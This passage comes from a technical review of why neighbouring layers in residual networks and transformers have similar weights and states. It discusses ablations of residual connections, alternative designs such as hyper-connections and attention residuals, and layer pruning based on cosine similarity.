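where W is the layer's weight matrix and act is an activation function such as ReLU. For random weights of this size, the expected continuity is 0.05.

At the first training step, before any weight had changed, the gradients of neighbouring layers had a continuity of 0.95. The continuity of the weights started at 0.04 and rose to 0.96 during training. Trained weights are the starting weights plus all the updates, so once the updates dominate, the weights take on the direction that the updates share.

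The paper checked this by making the updates small relative to the starting weights. The network still reached 96.8% accuracy with a weight continuity of only 0.047, so a residual network can learn the task without developing geometric continuity. Shrinking the starting weights brought continuity back to 0.958.

The paper attributes the similar gradients to similar error signals, which the residual connections pass backwards through the layers. Similar inputs probably matter at least as much. The gradient of W sums the outer products of error signals and input states, so the gradient's right singular vectors are mixtures of input states and its left singular vectors are mixtures of error signals. At the end of training, the gradients of neighbouring layers in a ReLU network had a continuity of 0.79 for the right singular vectors and 0.04 for the left ones. ReLU blocks the error signal at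 inactive units, which differ between layers, while the residual stream gives neighbouring layers nearly the same input.

The table shows what happened when the paper removed or replaced parts of the network. Each value is an average over three runs.

| Network | Accuracy | Continuity of summed gradients | Continuity of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, ReLU | 97.6% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Residual, no activation | 90.9% | 0.85 | 0.26 |
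| Residual, normalization but no activation | 92.4% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Residual, activation that changes only length | 95.7% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| No residual, ReLU | 72.7% | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| No residual, GELU | 93.9% | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| No residual, no activation | 70.6% | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The ReLU network without residual connections learned badly, so it is a poor comparison. The GELU network without residual connections is a better one. A residual network with a weakened tanh activation had about the same accuracy as the GELU network, 93.0%, but its continuity was 0.95, compared with 0.23 for the GELU network.

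Some similarity remains without residual connections, since 0.36 and 0.23 are well above chance. Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, found another kind of structure between neighbouring layers in networks without residual connections. Lee trained 512 five-layer networks on modular addition with each of two optimizers, changed one layer in a copy of each network, and measured how the other layers diverged as training continued. Early in training, the response was weak and had no stable relation to distance from the changed layer. Later, neighbouring layers responded most in almost every network. This measures how layers affect each other's learning, so it doesn't imply that their weights are alike.

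### Why the activation function matters

The most surprising result in the table is that the network with residual connections but no activation function had a continuity of 0.85 for its summed gradients but only 0.26 for its weights.

Without an activation function, each layer multiplies the state by I + W. One can rotate the coordinates between two layers and change both weight matrices to compensate, and the network still computes the same function. Because this symmetry leaves the loss unchanged, nothing keeps neighbouring layers in the same coordinates. The Adam optimizer rescales each weight's update separately, which moves the weights along the symmetry directions even though the gradient has no component along them.

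In a run with very small starting weights, continuity reached 0.99 after one pass through the data and then fell to about 0.19 by the fifteenth. The corresponding ReLU network stayed at about 0.95. Subtracting the part of each update that leaves the network's function unchanged kept continuity between 0.83 and 0.93 over the period in which it otherwise collapsed. Continuity still declined to 0.53 by the end, and the paper doesn't identify why. These results come from single runs, but they are good evidence that this drift causes the collapse.

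ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter turn then gives (0, 1). If the quarter turn comes first, (1, −1) becomes (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, a rotation between two layers generally changes what the network computes, and training counteracts it. All the layers therefore keep the same coordinates.

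To separate this effect from nonlinearity in general, the paper tried an activation that rescales every vector to length 1. It is nonlinear, but rotating before or after it gives the same result. Continuity reached 0.44, less than half of ReLU's, and the paper attributes the difference to ReLU breaking the rotational symmetry. The control supports this less clearly than the paper suggests, because its summed gradients had a continuity of only 0.48. The weights' continuity was nearly as high, so drift can't account for most of the difference from ReLU. The experiments that subtract the drift are more convincing.

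### Geometric continuity in transformers

In a transformer layer's attention block, the query and key matrices determine which positions a token attends to, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. In a gated MLP like Llama's, the gate and up matrices each project the input. The activation function applies only to the gate projection, which is then multiplied by the up projection, and the down matrix writes the product to the residual stream.

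*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* measures these matrices in Llama-3.1-8B and in an eight-layer transformer with 34 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The table gives the continuity of v₁ for matrices that read from the residual stream and of u₁ for those that write to it. The chance level is about 0.01 for Llama and 0.05 for the small model.

| Matrix | Llama-3.1-8B | Small transformer | Small transformer, no MLP activation |
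|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Key | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Value | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Output | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Gate | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Up | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Down | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Most of Llama's matrices have little or no continuity on the side that faces away from the stream. This is expected because neighbouring layers share coordinates only in the stream. The hidden units of one MLP, for example, have no natural counterparts in the next. In ResNet-50, an image network, convolutions that read directly from the stream had a v₁ continuity of 0.59, compared with 0.09 for those inside a block. However, the convolutions that write to the stream had no output-side continuity.

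Removing the MLP's activation lowered the gate matrix's continuity from 0.66 to 0.37 and raised perplexity only from 41.9 to 43.2. Without the activation, the gate and up matrices have interchangeable roles, and they had almost the same continuity. Conversely, applying an activation function to the value matrix's result raised the matrix's output-side continuity from 0.04 to 0.47 with no clear effect on perplexity.

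The value experiment used three runs per version, but the other results for small transformers come from one run each. Removing the activation changed the continuity of several attention matrices by almost 0.1, which could be noise, since the runs weren't repeated. The gate's continuity dropped by about three times as much.

The role of the residual connections is harder to test in transformers. Without them, the small transformer had a perplexity of 1,700 and a continuity close to chance in every matrix. It had learned almost nothing, so its weights are weak evidence of what residual connections do in a working model. The runs without normalization diverged.

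The pattern also varies between large models. Four of five other models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, resembled Llama-3.1-8B. In the fifth, Gemma-3-12B, the output and down matrices had little structure on the side facing the residual stream. Individual attention heads also showed little continuity in what they write in OLMo-2, which normalizes attention's output before adding it to the stream. Gemma 3 normalizes its sublayer outputs too, which might explain why Gemma-3-12B differed.

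### Jacobians before and after training

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) used an untrained model to separate architectural from learned structure. They computed full Jacobians, including the identity, for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and OLMo 3 7B, using the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For OLMo, they repeated this at initialization, after 471,000 training steps and at the end of pretraining. They passed each state through a layer as if it were a one-token text, so the Jacobians don't include attention to earlier tokens.

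One of their measures is the overlap between the 64 leading input directions of a layer and its 64 leading output directions. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama, trained | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

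Overlap can be high in late layers even if the layers' computation isn't symmetric, because adding a small matrix to the identity gives a nearly symmetric result. In Llama, the overlap stays below about 0.20 at every layer once the identity is removed. The identity's share of the Jacobian grows with depth, as one would expect if normalization makes layers less sensitive to small changes when the residual stream has a larger norm.

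Symmetry rises from early to late layers by 0.34 in untrained OLMo and by 0.43 in the trained model, so most of the rise is there before training begins. Training mainly extends it through the middle layers. The abstract describes the rise as learned rather than architectural, but elsewhere in the paper Fernando and Guitchounts call it a joint product of architecture and training, which fits these numbers better.

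The paper's case for a learned bottleneck is stronger. The product of all the layers' Jacobians describes how a small change at the input affects the final state. Its effective rank would be n if the change could spread equally along n directions. In OLMo, the effective rank was about 326 at initialization and 42 after training, roughly an eightfold drop. The paper describes the drop as two orders of magnitude, but that appears to compare the trained stack with a single untrained layer. The calculation kept only 512 directions, so the true value for the untrained model could be higher.

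The identity doesn't produce the bottleneck. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the part of each Jacobian that its eigenvalues don't account for, Llama's effective rank rose from about 7 to 45, and changing only the update Jacobians had nearly the same effect. But without a comparison between models trained on different data, or between models with and without residual connections, it isn't clear what in training creates the bottleneck.

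They find that the leading output directions of one layer overlap with the leading input directions of the next about as much as chance predicts, which seems to contradict Jacobian coupling. The exception is trained OLMo, where the overlap between update Jacobians averages 3.8 times chance and peaks in the middle layers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similarly weak match between neighbouring weight matrices in larger networks. This match appears shortly after training begins and then becomes more diffuse.

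The findings are compatible because Aubry and colleagues compare layers' input directions with each other and their output directions with each other. If every layer responds to the same direction v and writes in the same perpendicular direction u, coupling is perfect, but no layer responds to what the previous one wrote. A small change along v would grow exponentially with depth if u and v were the same, but it grows only linearly if they are perpendicular, because each layer then adds the same amount along u. The low overlap within Llama's update Jacobians suggests that the model is closer to the perpendicular case, so coupling alone doesn't explain exponential growth.

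### Training, architecture and data

Geometric continuity is at chance level in untrained weights, which would suggest that it is learned. But most of it disappears when the residual connections are removed, so it would also seem to be architectural. Both are correct, because residual connections can shape the weights only through gradients and so have no effect on them until training begins. For findings like this, asking what changes with the training data is more useful than asking whether the property is learned or architectural.

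In the small networks, continuity depended little on the data. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* repeated the experiment on six image datasets, from handwritten digits to photographs in 100 categories. On all six, continuity was above 0.92 with residual connections and ReLU, below 0.27 without ReLU, and between 0.38 and 0.48 without residual connections. A high value is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned to recognize.

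Thakur and Khoury encountered the same problem when they tried to tell from the weights whether one model descends from another. Independently trained models share the identity component, so it can't identify a model's ancestry. After they subtracted it, the average similarity between independent small GPT-2 models fell from 0.027 to 0.0015, while models derived from a common ancestor remained similar. What remains after the subtraction isn't purely a product of the data, because independently trained models also start from different random weights.

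Other features of alignment depend on the task. Li and Papyan found that the number of aligned directions increased with the number of classes in the dataset. A comparable experiment for language models would be to train the same architecture twice from the same starting weights, once on ordinary text and once on text with its words shuffled. If coupling were equally strong in both models, its strength would be poor evidence of language processing, but differences in the aligned directions could still show what the first model had learned from word order.

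## What happens when the residual path is removed or redesigned

Several of the networks without residual connections in the previous section had learned very little, so they are poor evidence of what the connections do. Experiments on the similarity of states have the same problem. The most convincing ones change only a small part of the network, or compare points on and off the residual path within a single trained model.

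### ResNets and vision transformers

Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA between all the layers of a 62-layer ResNet trained on small photographs, and the scores formed a grid. States just after an addition resembled each other, but activations inside the blocks did not show this similarity. The researchers attribute the grid to the architecture. A difference in training can't explain it, because both kinds of activation come from the same trained network and the same images. But activations inside a block also come from a different stage of the computation, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the addition.

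Similarity was also higher within each of the ResNet's groups of blocks than between groups. The network changes the resolution and the number of channels between groups, so the state can't pass through unchanged there. If carrying the state forward produces the similarity, it should drop at those points, though it could also drop because the groups compute different things.

Vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, have no such groups. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that vision transformer layers are much more uniform than those of ResNets, with high CKA even between early and late layers. They also found that the length of the carried-over state divided by the length of each sublayer's output, which is the inverse of the update ratio, was higher throughout the vision transformer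 than in a ResNet. The vision transformer's updates therefore turn the state less, so the orthogonal-update baseline predicts more similar layers.

The ratio differed between tokens, which an average over all tokens would hide. In the first half of the network, the class token (an extra token the model uses for classification) changed little, while the image patches received relatively long updates. In the second half, the pattern reversed.

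Raghu and colleagues tested the role of the path directly by training vision transformers with no residual connections in one chosen block. Layers before that block had very little similarity to layers after it, while layers on the same side of the block still resembled one another. Removing the connections from a middle block lowered performance by only 4%. This is the cleanest of the older ablations because every other block keeps its connections and the model still works.

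A block without residual connections could have kept CKA high by passing on a rotated copy of its input, since rotation doesn't change CKA. Instead, the trained block changed how the images' representations were arranged relative to one another, and CKA fell. The experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from the missing addition and how much from the rest of the network adapting to its absence.

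### MLPs and rotation between layers

Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, trained nine-layer MLPs on handwritten digits with and without residual connections. They measured each layer's similarity to the last layer by CKA and by cosine similarity, and its accuracy when the network's final classifier was applied to it. With residual connections, all three measures followed the same trend. Without them, the trend in CKA no longer matched the trend in cosine similarity or accuracy. They conclude that residual connections stop the representation from rotating between layers.

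This fits the earlier finding that neighbouring layers share coordinates only in the residual stream. In an MLP without residual connections, the order of a hidden layer's units is arbitrary, so the layer's cosine similarity with the next layer is arbitrary too.

Jiang and colleagues treat CKA's disagreement with accuracy as a failure of CKA, but accuracy has the same weakness as the cosine. The final classifier is trained on the last layer's coordinates, so it could fail on an earlier layer that separates the digits perfectly. Training a new classifier on each layer would show whether the information was there. A residual layer can also still make a quarter turn if its update is long enough, so the claim that residual connections eliminate rotation is too strong.

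Their theoretical explanation for the similarity assumes that training moves each state along a straight line from the first layer to the last, and shows that closer layers are then more alike. This assumption is stronger than necessary, because the orthogonal-update baseline gives the same ordering even though its path turns 90 degrees at every step.

### Similar layers without residual connections

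Layers can be highly similar even without a residual path. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen and colleagues found large blocks of similar layers in image networks. The blocks also appeared in networks trained without residual connections, provided the networks were wide enough. They could test only wide networks this way, because deep ones performed badly without the connections.

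Excess capacity seems to matter more. In networks with residual connections, the blocks appeared at smaller widths and depths when there were fewer training images. Nguyen and colleagues also trained classifiers on activations before and after each residual addition, and found that the residual connections still helped preserve information inside the blocks.

Kornblith and colleagues saw something similar in a plain convolutional network that they deepened by repeating its layers. With eight times as many layers, more than half the network had representations very similar to the last layer's, and the accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving before the halfway point. Their ResNets did not show this pattern. A network without residual connections can therefore have more similar layers than one with them, at least as measured by CKA.

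These results are compatible with the vision transformer experiment. The residual path guarantees high similarity when updates are short, but a network without residual connections can also have similar layers if training happens to preserve the dominant directions of variation. Subtracting its similarity from that of an ordinary network therefore doesn't isolate the effect of addition, since both numbers depend on capacity and training data.

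### Long skips that concatenate

A different approach keeps the ordinary residual connections and adds longer ones. *All are Worth Words* (Bao, Nie and colleagues, 2022) does this in U-ViT, a vision transformer that generates images by removing noise. Long skip connections run from early blocks to late ones, and the paper compares several ways of merging the early state s with the late state m.

Adding the early state directly to the late one gave no benefit. Bao and colleagues point out that the late state already contains the early one, because every block in between has added to it. If the early state is s and the blocks in between add u, the late state is m = s + u. Adding s again gives m + s = 2s + u, which only gives the early state more weight. It also makes the two states more alike. If u is perpendicular to s and equally long, their cosine similarity rises from 0.71 to 0.89.

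The best results came from concatenating the two states, which means joining them into one vector of twice the length, and then applying a learned matrix to return to the original length. This is equivalent to

new state = Am + Bs

where A and B are learned matrices. Bao and colleagues report that concatenation significantly changed the similarity between representations in the network, and take this as support for the design.

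Concatenation gives late blocks direct access to early states through B, but it also replaces the identity on the main path with A. A alone could make the blocks before and after the merge less alike. A third version, m + Bs, keeps the identity and adds the early state through a learned matrix. It improved image quality over having no long skips, but less than concatenation did. Comparing layer similarity under concatenation and under m + Bs would show how much replacing the identity matters.

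### Ten designs in DepthBench

*DepthBench*, from September 2026, compares ten designs built on the same Llama-like network. Each model in the main comparison has about 400 million parameters and trains on 8 billion tokens. The deeper models are narrower, so a model with 16 layers of width 1,216 and one with 32 layers of width 896 have nearly the same number of parameters. Three of the designs go up to 70 layers.

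Six designs keep a single running vector. Besides Pre-LN, they include Sandwich-LN (another name for Peri-LN) and LayerNorm Scaling. DeepNorm and KEEL normalize the stream after each addition, but first multiply the old state by a constant α:

h(l+1) = normalize(αh(l) + f)

With 32 layers, α is 2.8 in DeepNorm and 64 in KEEL. A sublayer output that is perpendicular to the state and equally long rotates the state by 19 degrees in DeepNorm and 0.9 degrees in KEEL. KEEL's design therefore almost guarantees high similarity, unless its sublayers learn to produce very long outputs. The sixth design, MoDA, keeps the Pre-LN stream and also lets attention retrieve information from earlier layers at the same token position.

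Hyper-connections replace the single stream with four. Each sublayer reads a learned mixture of the four streams and writes its output to all of them with learned weights. A learned 4 × 4 matrix also mixes the streams at every step, so the model can shrink old material without writing its negative. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) restrict this matrix to non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to about 1, which makes training more stable.

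Attention residuals (AttnRes) replace the running total with a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs. The weights depend on both the token and the sublayer reading the average. Block AttnRes, a version that needs fewer resources, adds up the outputs within each of eight blocks and averages over the block totals. Kimi K3 uses attention residuals and DeepSeek V4 uses a form of hyper-connections, so these designs are no longer only experimental, and findings about the ordinary residual stream may not apply to either model.

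The table gives the pattern of angular distances between layers and the validation loss, where lower is better.

| Design | What a sublayer reads | Angular distances | Loss as depth increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | Running total | Smooth, small in deep layers | Rises from 2.759 (16 layers) to 2.782 (32) |
| MoDA | Running total, plus earlier layers through attention | Smooth | No consistent gain |
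| Hyper-connections | Mixture of four streams | Larger and uneven | Falls from 2.729 (16) to 2.699 (32) |
| mHC | Mixture of four streams, with restricted mixing | Moderately uneven | Lowest at 24 layers |
| Full AttnRes | Average of all earlier outputs | Larger and uneven | Falls from 2.751 (16) to 2.718 (32) |
| Block AttnRes | Average of block totals | Smooth within blocks, sharp changes between them | 2.715 at 20 layers, 2.730 at 32 |

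Sandwich-LN, LayerNorm Scaling, DeepNorm and KEEL resemble Pre-LN in both respects. Hyper-connections and Full AttnRes kept improving up to 70 layers, even with the number of non-embedding parameters held fixed. At 1.6 billion parameters, Full AttnRes still benefited from depth, but hyper-connections showed no clear gain.

MoDA is a useful control because it gives every layer access to earlier layers but keeps the running total. Its states still change gradually from layer to layer, so access to earlier layers is not enough to make neighbouring states dissimilar. Block AttnRes supports the same conclusion within a single model, since its states change gradually while a total accumulates and abruptly when a new block begins.

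### Why the redesigned states are less alike

Hyper-connections and Full AttnRes both start training with essentially the same geometry as Pre-LN. Full AttnRes initially gives equal weight to every earlier output, so their average points in the same direction as their sum. With hyper-connections, the mixing matrix starts as the identity and each sublayer writes equally to all four streams, so all four are copies of an ordinary residual stream. Both architectures make the uneven geometry possible, but it must develop during training.

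In AttnRes, *DepthBench* compares the averages that successive layers read. These can differ simply because the weights do, so dissimilar states don't show that the layers themselves compute more varied things. Suppose three earlier outputs are perpendicular and equally long. If one layer weights them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and another weights them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the cosine between the two averages is 0.26, even though both layers read the same three outputs.

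For hyper-connections, the comparison uses all four streams joined into one vector. If the streams are perpendicular and the mixing matrix moves each one into the next position, the joined vectors before and after have a cosine of 0, even though the streams still contain the same information and CKA would be 1. The way the architecture combines outputs can therefore produce low similarity in these designs, just as it can produce high similarity in Pre-LN.

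Another result suggests that the unevenness can be superficial. *DepthBench* used the logit lens to get provisional predictions from a model with hyper-connections, and these approached the final prediction smoothly with depth, much as in Pre-LN. The test adds the four streams together, so their arrangement does not affect the result. In Full AttnRes, the predictions approached the final one much less steadily.

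The restriction in mHC explains why its states are closer to Pre-LN's. If the rows and columns of the mixing matrix sum to exactly 1, mixing leaves the average of the four streams unchanged. The average then follows

h̄(l+1) = h̄(l) + b · f

where f is the sublayer's output and b is the average weight with which it writes to the streams. This is an ordinary residual stream, and it is also what the model uses for its final prediction. The individual streams can still differ from their average, but repeated mixing tends to make them alike. *DepthBench* multiplied all the mixing matrices together and measured the effective rank of the result, which can be at most 4. It was 1.4 to 1.7 for mHC and 2.5 to 2.8 for unrestricted hyper-connections.

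Early in a Block AttnRes network, before any blocks are finished, the model gives almost no weight to the current total and keeps reading the embedding. In the 32-layer model this lasts for eight layers. Neighbouring layers in this stretch read nearly identical vectors, although hardly anything has accumulated. The high similarity here comes from rereading the embedding, whereas in Pre-LN it comes from the large accumulated total that neighbouring layers share.

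Models with uneven geometry don't reliably benefit from depth either. Block AttnRes and mHC both have less smooth states than Pre-LN, but neither improves consistently with more layers. Block AttnRes at 20 layers has a slightly lower loss than Full AttnRes at 32.

### The effect of the learning rate

The best learning rate was 0.002 for most of the designs, 0.001 for DeepNorm and 0.01 for LayerNorm Scaling. *DepthBench* compares losses at 400 million parameters using each design's best rate. It compares angular distances using a single rate of 0.002, because the learning rate strongly affects the representations. DeepNorm is missing from the angular distance comparison because its training diverges at that rate, and LayerNorm Scaling is trained at a fifth of its best rate.

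If all the designs share a learning rate, some models train badly and their geometry may reflect that, but if each design has its own rate, a difference in similarity could come from the rate instead of the design. Repeating the measurements at several rates for each design would show whether the contrast between smooth and uneven states is larger than the variation across rates within a design. The contrast between Pre-LN and Full AttnRes is the safest, since 0.002 was the best rate tested for both.

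The results at other sizes are less reliable. The 1.6-billion-parameter models all used a learning rate of 0.0005, without a search for a better one, and one 500-million-parameter model with hyper-connections failed because its gradients exploded. Poor tuning may explain the weaker results for large models with hyper-connections. Deeper models also use more computation at the same parameter count. Processing a 4,096-token text takes about 3.0 trillion operations in the shallowest 400-million-parameter models and 4.4 trillion in the deepest. Pre-LN models didn't improve with the same extra computation, so computation alone can't explain the gains.

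### Norm-agnostic networks

NAG, the design by Figliolia and Millidge that keeps only the perpendicular part of each update and scales it to the stream, makes similarity between neighbours much easier to interpret. The scaling includes a gain, which is the product of a learned number α for the layer and a factor m between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. The update ratio is therefore exactly αm, and the layer turns the stream by

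θ = arctan(αm)

Figliolia and Millidge grouped states that point in similar directions to see how much the norm matters in their standard models. Within these groups, the 10th percentile of the norm was 0.72 to 0.81 times the group's average, depending on the model, and the 90th percentile was 1.21 to 1.30 times the average. A perpendicular update with an r of 0.2 at the average norm would turn a state with 0.72 times that norm by 15.5 degrees and one with 1.30 times that norm by 8.7 degrees.

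α starts at 1/√l for layer l, which reproduces the orthogonal-update baseline with updates of equal length. At these values, ignoring m, the first layer turns the stream by 45 degrees and the fortieth by 9 degrees. After training, the average gain was nearly the same at every depth, so the even rotation is learned, although NAG makes it much easier to learn.

The total rotation over all layers grew roughly in proportion to depth in NAG and more slowly in the standard models. Figliolia and Millidge interpret the slower growth as a sign that late layers contribute less and less. Addition alone also predicts slower growth. If the embedding and all updates have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, doubling the number of updates from 20 to 40 increases the total rotation by only about 50%.

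NAG's advantage in training loss also appeared on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense text completion, where it grew from 0.9 percentage points with 18 layers to 1.9 with 40. These gains may not come from the rotation alone, because NAG also centres each update, adjusts its size for each token and uses the accumulated norm to set the confidence of predictions. All the models also used the same learning-rate schedule, which may suit some residual designs better than others.

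The design also changes how the states of different tokens relate to each other. In NAG, these states increasingly shared a common direction with depth, while the standard models had no such pronounced trend. The number of directions with substantial variation stayed fairly stable in NAG but rose in the late layers of the standard models. Controlling norm growth therefore doesn't prevent token states from converging, and in this comparison it coincided with more convergence.

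One of the similarity results still has the old confound. To find each layer's preferred direction, Figliolia and Millidge average the states that the layer reads, giving more weight to tokens with a larger m. Nearby layers have similar preferred directions, but they also read similar states, so their averages would be similar even if the values of m were unrelated. Subtracting the unweighted average of the states at each layer would remove this effect.

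### A failed reproduction and a misleading fix

Removing the residual path from a whole transformer is the most direct ablation but the hardest to interpret. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (Babariya, 2026) removed the residual connections around attention, the MLPs, or both. The study measures loss and norms rather than similarity between layers, but its problems would affect any geometric comparison.

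The smaller models have six layers and 10 million parameters and predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. The larger ones have 12 layers and 124 million parameters and train on web text. The table gives the validation loss. The second implementation differs from the first in several details, including shared weights for the embedding and output layers.

| Residual connections kept | 10M, first implementation | 10M, second implementation | 124M, second implementation |
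|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.48 | 1.50 | 4.58 |
| Around attention only | 3.35 | 1.58 | 6.04 |
| Around the MLPs only | 3.35 | 3.35 | 7.57 |
| Neither | 3.35 | 3.36 | 7.58 |

In the first implementation, removing either kind of connection seemed to ruin the model. In the second, the small model worked almost normally without the connections around its MLPs. Babariya did not test the implementation differences separately, so the reason the results differ is unknown. One difference is that the second implementation evaluates every model on the same fixed samples, but noisy evaluation is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 1.8.

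Babariya suspected that the cause was starting weights that were too small for a network without the connections, and tested this by multiplying each sublayer's output by a constant. The loss curves for constants from 0.25 to 4 were practically identical, because the optimizer, AdamW, adjusts the step size for each weight and had compensated for the constant within about 200 steps. The small model without MLP connections reached a loss of 1.54 with a constant of 2, but this apparent recovery was therefore misleading.

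Without the other settings, the recovery would have looked like good evidence that initialization was the problem. Compensation by the optimizer explains why all the constants gave the same result, but not why that result was so much better than 3.35. Some other difference from the first runs probably explains the improvement. Babariya dropped the interpretation and changed the experiment to rescale the starting weights.

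The result then failed to reproduce on different hardware. Three runs without the MLP connections ended with losses of about 2.29, 3.35 and 2.13. A later set of eight runs in a controlled environment gave a loss of 1.58 with very little variation, and the earlier failure is still unexplained. Even the intact 124-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.26 in one environment and 4.58 in another. That difference is almost as large as the effect of removing its MLP connections, so comparisons are reliable only within one set of runs.

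The asymmetry between attention and the MLPs held in the controlled runs at both sizes. Rank collapse is one possible reason, since attention without a residual connection tends to make all tokens alike. Babariya varied how far back attention could reach, but only in models that kept the residual connection around attention, so those experiments don't test this explanation.

The failed models had learned very little. Their loss stayed at 3.35 even though they had access to the preceding text, while a small model that could attend only to the current character reached 2.49.

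Measurements of such models can easily mislead. In the first implementation, the norm of the hidden state grew 1.4-fold in the intact model, 14-fold without the MLP connections and 5.4-fold without the attention connections. But both ablated models had failed to learn, and the recorded gradient in their first layer had fallen to practically zero by step 300. Their norms reflect failed training as much as architecture, so they are weak evidence that residual connections restrain norm growth, when addition would be expected to increase it.

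A better ablation would compare models that predict about equally well. For the vision transformer with one altered block, one could stop training an ordinary model once it reaches the same accuracy, then compare the two models' similarity scores. Comparing networks with and without residual connections would require a separate initialization and learning rate for each design. Even then, the two networks might solve the task differently, so part of any difference in their geometry could come from those solutions and not directly from the residual addition.

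## Whether similar layers do little work

A model may need a layer even if the layer's output is almost the same as its input. A short update is enough to make the two similar, and it can still contain information that later layers need. Sun and colleagues cited small angles between late layers, along with small losses from removing them, as evidence for the curse of depth, but the small angles alone don't show that those layers do little.

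### Layer pruning in 2024

Several papers in 2024 used this inference to shrink language models. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, gave each layer a Block Influence score,

BI = 1 − average cosine similarity between the states before and after the layer

and deleted the layers with the lowest scores. The score covers only neighbouring states, whereas the effective depth of Gahtan and colleagues averages similarity over all distances between layers. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) also treats a high cosine as a sign of low importance. It notes that norm growth biases the alternatives, since dot products make deep layers look more similar and Euclidean distances do the same for early ones. Cosine similarity avoids this bias but still depends on the update ratio.

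Men and colleagues derive the high similarity from the square-root growth of the norm at random initialization, and infer from it that a deep layer may play only a small role. The calculation is sound, but it doesn't depend on what the layers compute, so it would apply equally to a layer whose short update is essential to the model. The last layer is a counterexample in their own results, since removing it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. They suggest that its MLP works as part of the output classifier.

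Models with some layers deleted did surprisingly well on some tests. Removing a quarter of Llama-2-13B's layers lowered its MMLU score from 55.0 to either 54.7 or 52.2 (the paper gives both figures). But in a compressed Llama-2-7B, removing nine of 32 layers left MMLU at 43% while perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8. In the uncompressed model, a similar cut reduced the score on a summarization test from 19.4 to 0.7. MMLU only requires choosing among four answers, so a model can be badly damaged without its score falling much.

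In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) found the block of n consecutive layers with the smallest angle between its input and output, deleted it, and repaired the model with a little fine-tuning. They start from the fact that the final state is a sum of updates. If the updates were numerous and independent, losing one would hardly matter. They acknowledge that the updates aren't independent, because each layer's update depends on the earlier ones. But they argue that if the state changes slowly from layer to layer, deleting a layer changes the next layer's input only slightly. That is correct, but it doesn't follow that the next layer's output, or the model's, also changes only slightly.

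Gromov and colleagues used similarity to choose which layers to remove. Llama-2 models kept most of their MMLU accuracy until about half the layers were gone, while Qwen models lost it at about 20%. The loss on ordinary text rose steadily with every cut, and scores on HellaSwag and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, began to fall immediately. A simpler rule, deleting the deepest layers except the last, did almost as well after fine-tuning. Measuring similarity was therefore little better than choosing layers by their position.

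The residual connection also makes it possible to delete layers. Because neighbouring layers share coordinates in the stream, layer 12 can use the output of layer 10 when layer 11 is missing. Men and colleagues found that Mamba and RWKV, two language models that aren't transformers, also tolerate the loss of some layers, and they suggest that the redundancy is common to current language models. But both models also normalize the input to each block and add its output to a residual stream, so we can't conclude from them that the tolerance is independent of that design.

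### Layers labelled idle

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, divide a model into layers that form concepts, layers that reason and layers that produce text. They then split the reasoning layers into active and idle ones. They call layers idle where neighbouring states have a similarity above 95%, although in practice they use a threshold of 0.94. They argue that, because of the residual architecture, such high similarity means a layer contributes little new information.

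The residual architecture gives reason to doubt that conclusion. A layer's input and output can have a cosine similarity of 0.95 even when the layer adds a perpendicular update about a third as long as its input. If every layer added a perpendicular vector of equal length, the similarity would exceed the 0.94 threshold at every layer after the eighth, even though each layer contributed as much as the first.

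Shao and colleagues also tested the groups by storing the weights of one group at low precision and measuring accuracy. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy was highest on three of four tasks when the idle layers were stored this way. This is consistent with the label, but the idle group was never more than 1.7 percentage points ahead of the concept-forming or text-producing groups, and most of these gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. Accuracy was up to 5.7 points lower for the active group, but on one of the tasks that group contained 18 of the model's 32 layers, and reducing the precision of more layers should do more damage. The test also can't show that a layer is idle, because a layer stored at four bits per weight still performs most of its computation. Deleting groups of equal size would be a better test.

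### A small change that matters

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that the inference from high similarity to little work can fail completely. For any labelled dataset and any small positive ε, they construct a transformer that answers every question correctly and has one layer with a cosine score (1 minus the cosine similarity) of ε, the lowest in the model. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong.

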